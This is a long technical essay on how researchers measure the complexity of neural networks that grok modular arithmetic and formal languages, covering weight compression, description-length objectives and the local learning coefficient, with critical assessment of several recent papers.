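The ideal version of this count is Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest program that prints a given string. Switching from one programming language to another changes K by at most the length of a translator between them. This difference is negligible for a gigabyte of data, but not for a table of a few kilobytes.

Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

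No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That longer program might take only a few thousand bits (if it took more, we could raise the threshold), so the string it prints would have a complexity of at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction.

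Trying all the short programs can't reliably find the shortest one that prints a given file, because some run forever and no general test can identify them. A search can keep finding shorter programs without ever proving that one is the shortest. File compression also gives only an upper limit on the shortest program's length, since a compressed file and its decompressor together make a program that prints the original.

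### The two-part code

A short description of a model is worth little if the model explains nothing. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, therefore adds two costs and prefers the model M with the smallest total:

C(M) + H(D | M).

C(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model. H(D | M) is the number needed to write down the data D for someone who already has the model. If the model gives the right answer a probability q, that answer takes −log₂ q bits, so an answer predicted with probability 1 takes none. The cross-entropy loss is the average of this quantity measured in nats instead of bits, and a loss of 1 equals about 1.44 bits per answer.

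For the 2,554 training answers in 20% of the addition table modulo 113, the costs are:

| Model | Model cost | Answer cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | almost nothing | 2.2 kilobytes | 2.2 kilobytes |
| Table of half the answers | 1.1 kilobytes | 1.1 kilobytes | 2.2 kilobytes |
| Table of all the answers | 2.2 kilobytes | nothing | 2.2 kilobytes |
| Rule, with the meaning of each symbol | 97 bytes | nothing | 97 bytes |

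Storing an answer in the table moves 6.82 bits from one column to the other without changing the total, which only a rule can lower.

### Cutting, rounding and compressing

A trained network's weights contain a lot of randomness from initialization and training, which no compressor can shrink. DeMoss and colleagues remove much of it with lossy compression. A JPEG file omits detail that people hardly see, and their method omits detail in the weights that hardly affects the loss. It works as follows:

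1. Choose a share τ between 0 and 1 and a rounding step Δ.
2. Cut each weight matrix to low rank, keeping its strongest directions until their singular values add up to at least a share τ of the total.
3. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
4. Run the simplified network on the training data, and reject it if its loss differs from the original network's by the tolerance ε or more.
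5. If it passes, compress its weights with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and record the size.
6. Repeat with other values of τ and Δ, and report the smallest file.

Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose each new pair of settings, treating the file size of any rejected network as infinite.

Low rank saves space because storing k directions of an m × n matrix takes about k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. A 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but storing 13 of its directions takes 8,320 numbers. Above 102 directions, the low-rank form would take more numbers than the original, so the procedure keeps the full matrix and only rounds its entries.

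A looser tolerance removes more detail and gives a smaller file. In principle, the best tolerance minimizes the two-part total. When DeMoss and colleagues calculated that total, they used a tolerance of 1, which can lengthen the encoding of 2,554 answers by as much as 460 bytes. This is loose enough that the simplified network may get many training questions wrong that the original got right, because a wrong answer can add as little as 0.69 to the loss.

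The file size also depends on how the network's weights are scaled, even when its function stays the same. DeMoss and colleagues use one rounding step for all matrices, for simplicity. A step of 0.5 preserves a weight of 1 on each side of a ReLU. Rescaling these weights to 10 and 0.1 leaves the function unchanged, but the same step then rounds the 0.1 to zero. The rescaled network therefore needs a finer step and probably a larger file.

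### The rise and fall of complexity

DeMoss and colleagues tested the procedure on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. They trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the table for addition and multiplication, and two-layer transformers on 30% for subtraction and division. On all four tasks, the regularized networks' compressed files were largest during memorization and shrank as the networks generalized. Networks without regularization never generalized, and their files tended to stay large.

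An untrained network only guesses, so setting all its weights to zero hardly changes its loss, and its compressed file can be almost empty. The file size rises once the network has memorized thousands of answers, because rounding the weights heavily would spoil them. A small file is therefore a sign of a rule only if the network also answers its training questions correctly.

The fall in complexity is harder to interpret because the networks that stayed complex had no weight decay. In the others, weight decay alone would shrink the random starting weights by more than 99% within 5,000 steps. Losing that noise should make the file smaller whether or not the network learns a rule. The cutting and rounding already discard some of the noise, but probably not all of it. Networks trained on random answers with the same weight decay would have been a better negative control. The existing control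 is also weaker for subtraction and division, where DeMoss and colleagues note that the unregularized networks collapsed during memorization.

They also tried to make networks simpler with a new regularizer. It adds 0.1 times the spectral entropy of the weight matrices (the logarithm of their effective rank) to the loss. It also adds random noise to the weights each time the network runs in training. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 for addition and multiplication and 0.001 for the other tasks, which makes much finer detail in the weights useless.

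A positive weight with a maximum of λ and a precision of δ holds log₂(λ/δ) bits, which is about 6.6 bits when λ is 1 and δ is 0.01. Weight decay reduces λ, but a network can keep the same information if δ shrinks too, so noise is added to limit how small δ can get.

The networks trained with the full regularizer, which also included weight decay, grokked and ended with the lowest effective rank and the smallest files. The regularizer succeeded, but this result only weakly supports the measure, because training had removed high rank and fine detail, and the compression procedure exploits the absence of both.

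### How much depends on the compressor

Compressing the weights with bzip2 alone, without first cutting or rounding them, barely reveals grokking. DeMoss and colleagues found that the compressed file sizes varied so little during training that they would look flat on the scale of the paper's other results. The sizes dipped slightly around step 1,000, when the regularized networks generalized.

Rounding without the low-rank step gave files about twice as large. The rise and fall still appeared in some regularized networks, but not in those trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay alone. These failures matter because weight decay alone is the usual way to produce grokking and addition is the standard task.

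On those two tasks, the low-rank step must be what reveals the pattern. The file size may therefore add little information beyond effective rank, which DeMoss and colleagues also measured. Effective rank fell as the regularized networks generalized and stayed near its maximum in the unregularized ones.

If so, the procedure should have trouble with networks that generalize at high rank. Mehendale and Chopra's MLP needed 89 directions in its first layer to keep its test accuracy. That layer has 194 inputs and 128 hidden units, so reducing its rank saves space only if fewer than 78 directions are kept. The procedure would therefore have to rely on rounding, and it might not detect that this network had grokked. DeMoss and colleagues tested the procedure only on transformers.

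### Comparing the files with the table

DeMoss and colleagues plot their file sizes without listing them, but they report files 30 to 40 times smaller than those from plain bzip2. Their one-layer transformer has about 226,000 weights, which take up about 900 kilobytes. If plain bzip2 barely shrinks them, their smallest files would be roughly 23 to 30 kilobytes, or about one bit per weight.

The falling curve shows that the grokked network became easier to describe, but its description is still two to three times the size of the full 10.9-kilobyte addition table and at least ten times the 2.2 kilobytes needed for the training answers. By the two-part code's standard, the network has not compressed its training data, and sending the answers directly would take far fewer bits.

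Part of the problem is that bzip2 exploits repeated sequences of bytes and cannot detect that weights follow a cosine. Mehendale and Chopra found 8 to 13 directions in grokked transformers. If each main matrix in the network that DeMoss and colleagues used needed only that many, the directions would still take about 18,000 numbers, or 9 kilobytes at four bits each. Someone who knew that the embedding consists of waves could replace each wave with its frequency and save most of the embedding's share of that space, but that knowledge comes from circuit analysis.

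### What the generalization bound requires

A short enough description can guarantee that a network generalizes. There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits many random examples by luck. The bound that DeMoss and colleagues use makes this precise. With K in bits, it is

test error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails for a random choice of training set. Any upper limit on K, such as a compressed file size, gives a valid bound.

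All the bounds that DeMoss and colleagues calculated were vacuous, meaning that they were too high to rule out any possible error rate. For a network with perfect training accuracy that compresses to between 23 and 30 kilobytes, the bound on the error for addition would be between 500% and 570%. They consider this unsurprising because the networks are very large for such a small dataset.

The formula also gives the largest file that would support a useful guarantee. For 2,554 training examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the limits are:

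| Guaranteed error | Largest file |
|---|---|
| Below 100% | 917 bytes |
| Below 79% | 576 bytes |
| Below 50% | 227 bytes |
| Below 10% | 7 bytes |

The bound on the error rate can distinguish a rule from a table only if it is below 79%. It covers all 12,769 questions, including those in the training set, and a network that stored 2,554 answers and guessed the rest would get about 79% of all the questions wrong. The files would have to be at least 40 times smaller to rule out such a network.

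A lookup table can never give an informative error bound. Each stored answer adds 6.82 bits to K and one example to n, so the bound stays at about 154% whatever the table's size. The 20-byte Python rule would guarantee an error below 16%, or below 33% after adding 77 bytes to specify what the symbols mean. The bound could therefore distinguish the table from the rule in principle, but with this little data even the ideal description of the rule gives a rather weak guarantee.

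A larger modulus would make the test fairer. At p = 1,009, 20% of the table is about 204,000 answers, which take 254 kilobytes to store. A transformer of the same width would have about 455,000 weights, or 57 kilobytes at one bit each. The file would have to be below 47 kilobytes to rule out a table with guesses. If such a network grokked and compressed as well as the smaller ones, its file would be far smaller than the table, and the bound would be close to informative.

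### The linear mapping number

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) tried to measure complexity without compressing a file. In *Grokking as Compression*, they estimated how many different linear functions a network uses. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes one linear function in each. Their linear mapping number extends this count to networks with smooth activation functions.

To calculate it, one takes two inputs and moves from one to the other in a straight line, recording the network's outputs at 21 evenly spaced points. For each output, r² measures how well a straight line fits the 21 values. The average r² over all outputs is the linear connectivity of the pair. It is 1 if every output changes linearly and 0 if every output follows a symmetric parabola. The connectivities of all pairs form a matrix, and the linear mapping number is

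2^(−Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the share of each eigenvalue in the total, ignoring signs. This is the effective rank formula applied to a table of similarities. If the inputs form c equal groups with perfect connectivity inside each group and none between them, the result is exactly c.

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark trained three-layer networks on 80% of the possible inputs for three tasks: addition modulo 31, combining rearrangements of four objects, and digit-by-digit XOR of five-digit binary numbers. On addition, the network had memorized its training examples by step 200 and generalized by step 7,600. On every task, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorization and generalization, almost in proportion to the test loss. The weight norm had a more complicated relationship with the test loss.

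Unlike the weight norm, this measure doesn't change if one doubles all the output scores, because r² ignores scale. But it has problems of its own:

- It was informative only when Liu, Zhong and Tegmark started from the first hidden layer. From the embedding or the second hidden layer, the number levelled off soon after memorization.
- An untrained network is nearly linear, so its inputs also have high connectivity. As with compressed files, low complexity can mean that the network has learned nothing.
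- On XOR, the number rose again after the network generalized and then fell. Its turning points were 15 and 20, which equal 5 × 3 and 5 × 4. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark suggest that the network switched between treating (0, 1) and (1, 0) as one case and as two for each digit, but they did not examine its internals to check.

If their explanation is right, a network that switches from one correct rule to another can look as if its complexity is rising toward memorization. They also included no networks that memorized without generalizing, so the steady fall has no negative control.

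### Weight entropy and gradient entropy

Golechha proposed a much simpler number, the absolute weight entropy:

−Σ |w| ln |w|,

where the sum runs over all the weights. Despite its name, it isn't an entropy in the usual sense, because the absolute weights do not add up to 1. A hundred weights of 0.1 give 23.0, and doubling them all gives 32.2. A hundred weights of 1 give zero, and a hundred weights of 10 give −2,303. For small weights, the number mostly follows their total size, so it shares the weight norm's sensitivity to scale. It also ignores where each weight is, so shuffling all the weights would destroy the network without changing its weight entropy.

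In *NeuralGrok*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to the gradient, the list of changes that would reduce the loss fastest. They used three methods to train transformers on half the table for addition modulo 97. With each method, the gradient entropy rose while the network memorized its training questions and fell while it generalized. They interpret the fall as the network compressing what it had memorized into a general pattern.

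A simpler explanation is that the gradient got smaller. Gradients shrink when a network fits its training data well, and the formula's value falls with them. A memorizing network would eventually have small gradients too. The paper's training method, which passes the gradient through a small auxiliary network and rescales it to a fixed length, produced a result that fits this explanation. The entropy of the original gradients peaked sharply around step 500, but the entropy of the rescaled gradients changed smoothly. This isn't conclusive, because the auxiliary network also changes the relative sizes of the gradient's entries.

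### Block decomposition

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, estimated Kolmogorov complexity from small patterns in the weights. They sorted each layer's weights into four equally large groups by value, replaced each weight with its group number, and cut the resulting grid into blocks of 4 × 4. The estimate adds up

complexity of the block + log₂(number of times it occurs)

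over all the distinct blocks. A block that occurs 64 times therefore adds only 6 bits to the cost of a single copy.

The complexity of each block comes from a precomputed list. To compile such a list, researchers run huge numbers of tiny programs and count how often each pattern appears. A pattern that a fraction m of the programs produce gets a complexity of −log₂ m, so common patterns count as simple. Zhang and colleagues describe these complexities for blocks of zeros and ones, of which 65,536 are possible. With four possible values per weight, about 4.3 billion blocks are possible, and the paper does not explain where their complexities come from.

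In 48-layer transformers learning arithmetic modulo 97 from half the table, the estimate stayed high until step 1,000, dropped sharply by step 10,000, and was lowest at step 100,000. Sorting the weights into equal groups removes their overall scale, so the drop cannot be explained by all the weights shrinking uniformly.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two controls. The estimate stayed high in networks trained on random labels. When they shuffled the weights of a network that had generalized, the estimate returned almost to its initial level, so it depends on how the weights are arranged. It may depend on the arrangement too much, because reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes which weights share a block without changing any output. Reordering the units of a grokked network would show how much of the drop in the estimate remains, but the paper doesn't report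 this test.

The estimate agreed closely with simpler measures. Effective rank, stable rank and the sum of the singular values all fell at the same time, and block decomposition showed only a slightly sharper transition. This is another case where a supposedly more general measure of complexity adds little information beyond rank.

It is also unclear how much the number of groups matters. Zhang and colleagues report the same timing with two, four or eight groups. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) tested block decomposition on language models with 70 million to 1 billion weights and found that reducing each weight to one of two values hid the fall in complexity. Another rounding method tracked the fall better, even when the calculation used only the leading bit of each weight.

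## Training networks to be short programs

Researchers can train a network to minimize its description length instead of compressing it after training. This would produce compact algorithms only if the right program has the shortest description and training can reach it. Both conditions are easiest to check on tasks for which someone can write an exact network by hand, because researchers can then compare its description length with that of a trained approximation.

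### A network that counts

The standard example is the language aⁿbⁿ, which contains every string of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. A network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. After an a, it can only assign probabilities to the next symbol, but once it has read the first b, the rest of the string is certain.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an exact network for this language. It is an LSTM, a type of network that carries a small memory from one symbol to the next. One memory cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, so reading aabb gives 1, 2, 1 and 0, and at 0 the network predicts the end of the string. The cell follows the rule

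new memory = f × old memory + i × input,

where the input is +1 for an a and −1 for a b. The gates f and i must both equal 1 for the count to be exact. A gate only approaches 1 as the number fed into it grows, so Lan and colleagues fed in 127, which makes the difference from 1 negligible.

With smaller weights, the memory gradually loses the count. If the input to f is 7, the gate equals 0.9991, and the memory keeps 98% of a count over 20 steps but only 25% over 1,500. The longest training string had 21 a's, so making the weights large enough to keep the count over much longer strings barely reduces the training loss, and a penalty on the weight norm pushes the weights down.

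Lan and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The one with the lowest validation loss handled every string up to n = 72, then began to accept strings with one b too few. On strings up to n = 1,500, it correctly predicted 77.3% of the symbols that can be predicted with certainty, while the exact network predicted all of them. At the probabilities used to generate the strings, only about one in 200 billion has an n of 73 or more. The training data therefore can't distinguish the two networks, and only a measure of the networks themselves could.

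### Counting the bits in a weight

Lan and colleagues wrote each weight as a fraction with a sign. A whole number with d binary digits takes 2d + 1 bits: d ones and a zero to announce its length, then the digits themselves. The weight 2/5 takes 1 bit for the sign, 5 for the 2 and 7 for the 5, or 13 in total. The same code gives these costs:

| Weight | Square of the weight | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
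| 2/5 | 0.16 | 13 |
| 127 | 16,129 | 19 |
| 0.337 (337/1000) | 0.11 | 41 |

A penalty on squared weights penalizes 127 about 140,000 times as much as 0.337, but 127 takes less than half as many bits to encode. A small weight can also contain a lot of information in its later digits, which a norm penalty doesn't measure.

### L1, L2 and description length

For each objective, Lan and colleagues looked for the lowest score near the exact network and near the best trained one. They varied the weights along two random directions and calculated the score at 51 × 51 points. L1 is the sum of the absolute weights and L2 is the sum of their squares. The accuracies belong to the lowest-scoring network in each area:

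| Objective | Score near exact network | Test accuracy | Score near trained network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.358 | 100% | 0.358 | 77.3% |
| Loss + 0.1 × L1 | 250 | 100% | 16.7 | 77.2% |
| Loss + 1 × L1 | 2,480 | 0% | 163 | 0.1% |
| Loss + 0.1 × L2 | 37,200 | 99.9% | 42.3 | 77.2% |
| Loss + 1 × L2 | 372,000 | 99.9% | 420 | 70.4% |
| Description length | 3,920 | 100% | 5,880 | 78.0% |

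Both norm penalties are far lower for the approximation than for the exact network, but description length is lower for the exact network. This is a counterexample to the assumption, made in the efficiency argument for modular addition, that a general rule needs smaller weights than a lookup table. Exact counting in an LSTM needs very large weights.

A random slice around the exact network misses the direction in which the L2 penalty does the most damage. The penalty therefore looks almost harmless there, with the lowest-scoring neighbour still getting 99.9%. Halving every weight would reduce the penalty by three quarters and barely affect the gates, since 63.5 also makes them almost exactly 1. Training could keep shrinking the weights until the network starts to lose count.

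Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started training from networks that were exact solutions for formal languages. Training moved away from these solutions with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty, but not with a description-length penalty that also encodes weights as fractions.

Training without a penalty moves away from the exact network because that network doesn't have the lowest possible training loss. It predicts another a with probability exactly 70%, but the frequency in a finite sample usually differs slightly, so a network can lower its loss by fitting the sample's random variation.

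The evidence for description length is weaker than it appears in the table. Changing a weight from 127 to 126.837 lengthens its encoding from 19 bits to 57, so almost any network with round weights, right or wrong, would look like a minimum among its neighbors. The comparison with the trained network is also somewhat unfair. Lan and colleagues converted its weights to the nearest fractions with denominators up to 1,000, but did not check how much more coarsely they could round them without changing the network's behavior. Part of the 1,960-bit gap may therefore arise because a person chose one set of weights and gradient descent produced the other.

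### Searching for the shortest network

An earlier experiment, in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021), avoids this problem because every candidate network had fractions as weights from the start. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. The changes could add or remove units and connections as well as alter weights. Gradient descent can't minimize this kind of description length because the number of bits jumps up and down with tiny changes in a weight.

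They ran the same search on aⁿbⁿ with five objectives. Losses are in bits per symbol, and the test loss can be lower than the training loss because the test strings are much longer:

| Objective | Hidden units | Connections | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network length alone | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Data fit alone | 126 | 299 | 0.373 | infinite |
| Data fit + L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.376 | 0.553 |
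| Data fit + L2 | 6 | 33 | 0.375 | infinite |
| Data fit + network length | 1 | 7 | 0.381 | 0.258 |

An infinite loss means that the network gave zero probability to a symbol that then appeared. Of the four objectives that included data fit, the full description-length objective led to the highest training loss but the best possible test loss. Since the search method was the same throughout, this is the best evidence that the objective is responsible for the result, although Lan and colleagues report only one result for each penalty.

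The winning network has a single hidden unit that goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. Lan and colleagues traced the value of every unit and proved that the network's predictions are correct to within one part in a million for every n. They also found a network that adds binary numbers of any length after training on numbers up to 20, and proved it correct. The best conventional network got 79.4% on the same task. The proofs were possible because the networks were small enough to read, and they provide a guarantee that a low score alone would not.

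Two of their other results distinguish a failure of the search from a failure of the measure. On strings with two kinds of nested brackets, the search ended with a network that scored 148,497 bits and made some mistakes. A hand-built network that handles the brackets correctly scored lower, at 147,804 bits, so the measure ranked the two correctly but the search did not find the better one.

In three runs on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with 500 training strings, the network with the best description-length score on the training data got 97.6% on the test, while a network from another run got 100%. Lan and colleagues suggest that an unlucky sample can cause this. A better description-length score therefore does not prove that a network has learned the right rule, even among networks found by the same search.

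### What an asymptotically optimal objective promises

The fraction code is one of many ways to encode a network, and each makes different networks look simple. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) looked for an objective for transformers that depends less on the choice of code. The ideal score is the smallest total length of a two-part code in which the model's length is its Kolmogorov complexity. A transformer has a limited number of layers and input length, so it can run only programs that stay within certain time and memory limits. An objective is asymptotically optimal if, as those limits grow, its minimum falls to within a constant of the ideal score, and that constant doesn't depend on the data.

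Shaw and colleagues proved that such objectives exist by showing how a transformer can simulate a general-purpose computer. Special tokens at the start of the input hold the program, and every layer uses the same weights to continue the computation. The objective then includes a penalty for the length of the program and a fixed penalty for the rest of the network, however many layers it has.

That objective is useless for training because it rules out all weights that don't encode a program in this exact way. They constructed a second one that gradient descent can minimize. It gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value, and penalizes how far that distribution departs from a mixture of bell curves shared by many weights. If the weights take only a few values, a value shared by a fraction p of them takes −log₂ p bits per weight. When 99% of the weights are zero,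 a thousand of those zeros take about 14.5 bits. A weight that doesn't affect the answers adds no penalty, because its distribution can match the mixture. In principle, leftover noise in the weights therefore doesn't have to be stored, as it does with a file compressor.

Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee has limits. The constant matters less as the data get more complex, but for a small dataset, such as the 2.2 kilobytes of answers in the addition task, it could easily be larger than everything else. The guarantee also applies only to the minimum of the objective, which training may never reach.

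Their analysis is also evidence against using low rank as a substitute for description length. When they stored the program in the MLP weights instead of the input tokens, the rank of the matrices grew in proportion to the program's length. These matrices have a short description despite their high rank, as an identity matrix does.

### Starting from random weights

Shaw and colleagues tested the trainable objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They trained 42-layer transformers on 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. For comparison, they used a compiler to translate an exact program into weights. The program goes through the string one digit per layer and flips a stored bit at every one. All three networks answered every training question correctly:

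| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training answers | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss alone | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Sending the training answers directly would take 100,000 bits, one for each string. The compiled program is about 115 times shorter than that, and the network trained from random weights is 28 times longer. The right program therefore scores far better on the objective than the trained network, but training did not come close to finding the program. An undiscovered network could be even shorter and still fail on longer strings, so this doesn't prove that the right program has the lowest score.

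Changing the optimizer didn't help. Plain gradient descent reached 2.44 million bits instead of 2.81 million, but encoding the training answers took another 158,000 bits, more than guessing would take.

Shaw and colleagues ran a much smaller test that hints at what goes wrong. They trained a two-layer network to copy four binary digits. A hand-set solution took 98.7 bits in total, and the best result of training from random weights took 337. With the penalty at full strength, the network's weights took under 3 bits, but it got only 54% of the answers right, so it had learned almost nothing. In the hand-set solution, the shared mixture has several narrow peaks, so repeated values take few bits. During training from random weights, the mixture collapsed into one broad peak, which Shaw and colleagues suspect is part of the reason for the failure.

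Earlier attempts had similar problems. Ollivier and Blier found in *The description length of deep learning models* that variational methods, which include this objective, compressed data surprisingly badly even though they are meant to minimize description length. Incremental encoding worked much better. It encodes each batch of answers using a network trained on the previous batches, without sending the weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra code length from learning along the way is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. But the limit applies to a code based on which weights the training algorithm tends to produce, so a network can have a short description because training often finds it rather than because its program is simple.

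### Why training misses the short program

Gradient descent is good at adjusting numbers but bad at choosing between programs. In *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026), it found the right constants in every run when the program was given. The paper contrasts this with a 2016 system that also had to choose the instructions and succeeded from only about 2% of random starting points. More detailed supervision can help. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that networks trained by gradient descent on intermediate steps as well as answers learned arithmetic that worked on much longer numbers than those in training.

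Parity may also be a harder target for a transformer than its 870 bits suggest. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the length of rules written in C-RASP, a small programming language designed to match what transformers can compute. They proved that, for certain versions of C-RASP, the number of examples sufficient to identify a rule for strings of every length grows at most exponentially with the length of the rule's shortest expression.

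For parity on strings with at most k ones, their expression grows as a power of k, so the upper limit on the number of examples needed is exponential in k. For checking whether a string has at least about k ones, the expression grows only as a power of log k, and the limit is far lower. In their experiments, transformers generalized to longer strings much better on this counting task than on parity. The contrast suggests that a program can be short in one language but long in the language that matters for training, although an upper limit doesn't prove that parity needs so many examples.

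Another possible factor is how much of the weight space the exact solutions fill, since training should be more likely to end in a large region than a small one. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies this volume for one-layer transformers. According to the paper, differences in volume may not translate exactly into differences in accuracy, because the starting weights and the optimizer can concentrate training in particular parts of the space.

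## What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is also based on the volume of good solutions in weight space, but only near the trained weights. A solution counts as simple if many nearby settings work almost as well, because the weights then only need to be specified roughly, and as complex if they must be specified precisely.

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The settings with a loss below a tolerance ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so this near-optimal region has a width of 2√ε. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the width is 2ε^(1/4), which shrinks much more slowly:

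| Tolerance | Width for w² | Width for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

The LLC is the exponent of ε, usually written λ. It is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. With more weights, the width becomes a volume, V(ε), and for small tolerances

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out. Sumio Watanabe introduced this exponent for the weight space as a whole in 2001, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighborhood of a single solution. They describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a solution each time a small tolerance halves.

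If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, each of the d weights contributes a factor of √ε to the volume, so λ is d/2. In such a model, every solution has the same LLC, so the LLC provides no information beyond the number of weights.

### Redundant weights

The network with one weight on each side of a ReLU multiplies a positive input by w₁w₂ when both weights are positive. If the right answer is the input itself, the loss is proportional to (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero for every pair of positive weights whose product is 1. These pairs form a curve, and the loss rises quadratically with distance from it. The near-optimal region is therefore a band of fixed length whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2, compared with 1 for two weights without redundancy.

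Redundancy can combine with the flatter kind of minimum. A loss of w₁²w₂⁴ gives an LLC of only 1/4 at the origin.

Watanabe calls a model regular if different weights give different predictions and every small change in the weights changes the predictions to first order. The second condition means that the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular, and Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how they learn from data.

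Neural networks violate both conditions. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, list several reasons besides ReLU rescaling:

- If a hidden unit never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value.
- If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value.
- If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

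Swapping two hidden units also leaves the function unchanged, but the swapped network is usually far from the original in weight space, so the swap doesn't affect the local volume. The first item on the list depends on the data, and so does the LLC.

The local learning coefficient should differ between lookup solutions and compact algorithms. Storing thousands of unrelated answers would probably require precise values for many weights, while a rule could leave most of them free to vary.

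### What a Bayesian learner prefers

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all of them, giving more to those that fit the n training examples better. The probability of a whole region depends both on how well its best weights fit and on how much volume surrounds them. The negative logarithm of this combined amount, before normalization, is the region's free energy. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

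F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average training loss at the best weights. The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. For a regular model, λ is d/2, and the formula becomes the classical Bayesian information criterion.

If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower LLC is more probable. With 1,000 examples and an LLC difference of 2, it is about 1,000², or a million, times more probable, ignoring constant factors. *Patterning* (2026) calls this effect internal model selection, a term from Watanabe.

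When two solutions differ in loss, the amount of data determines which has the lower free energy. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 lower than solution B, but an LLC 30 higher. B has the lower free energy up to about 31,000 examples, and A does beyond that, because nL grows faster than log n. A lookup table has a high loss on new examples, so as new data arrive its free energy grows in proportion to n, while an exact rule's grows only with log n.

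The LLC, λ, also determines how well a Bayesian learner generalizes. When the number of training examples n is large, the learner's test loss exceeds the best possible loss by about λ/n, according to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024). If the 226,000-weight transformer of Nanda and colleagues were regular, λ would be half the weight count, or 113,000, and the formula would give an excess of about 29 with 3,831 examples. Guessing gives a loss of only 4.7. The formula isn't meant for so few examples per weight, but half the weight count is clearly a poor measure of this network's complexity.

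A low LLC doesn't always mean a simple function, however. Lau and colleagues constructed a model with one weight between 0 and 1,

f(x) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple rule, such as returning the input unchanged, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes the table at w = 0. Near there, its error is proportional to w⁸ and its squared error to w¹⁶, so the LLC is 1/16. At w = 1, where it computes the rule, the LLC is 1/2. A Bayesian learner with this model would favor the table if both fitted the data equally well.

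Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived because the weights of a real network act more like a program's code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. That seems right, but it makes the connection between a low LLC and a compact algorithm a hypothesis about neural networks rather than a consequence of the theory.

### The gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for stochastic gradient descent, which is the theory's main limitation. The free energy formula depends on the number of examples and has no term for training steps. In a grokking run, the training set stays the same while the network changes from a lookup table to a rule over thousands of steps. The formula can at best predict which solution the network ends up with, but not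 how long the change takes.

The two kinds of learning become similar if one adds the right random noise to gradient descent. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies this case in the limit of very small learning rates. In one example, the loss is x⁴y², which is zero along both axes. Away from the origin, the LLC is 1/2 on the x-axis and 1/4 on the y-axis. A network that starts on the x-axis moves randomly along it, but the low-loss valley widens toward the origin, so the network tends to drift that way. Once it reaches the y-axis, it stays there. Noise alone therefore takes the network to the solutions with the lower LLC.

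Larsson's analysis assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that the loss is analytic, a very strong form of smoothness, so it does not cover ReLU networks or the uneven noise of ordinary training. Larsson also identifies the likely limiting behavior but does not prove that training converges to it. Gradient descent with this noise is already close to the standard method for sampling from a Bayesian learner's distribution, so the result covers the easiest part of the gap between Bayesian learning and ordinary training.

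*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) argues that the long-run distribution of the weights under ordinary stochastic gradient descent resembles a modified Bayesian distribution, limited by which regions training can reach. This limit is important here because training can fail to reach a solution that scores far better than the one it finds, as the experiments with description-length objectives showed.

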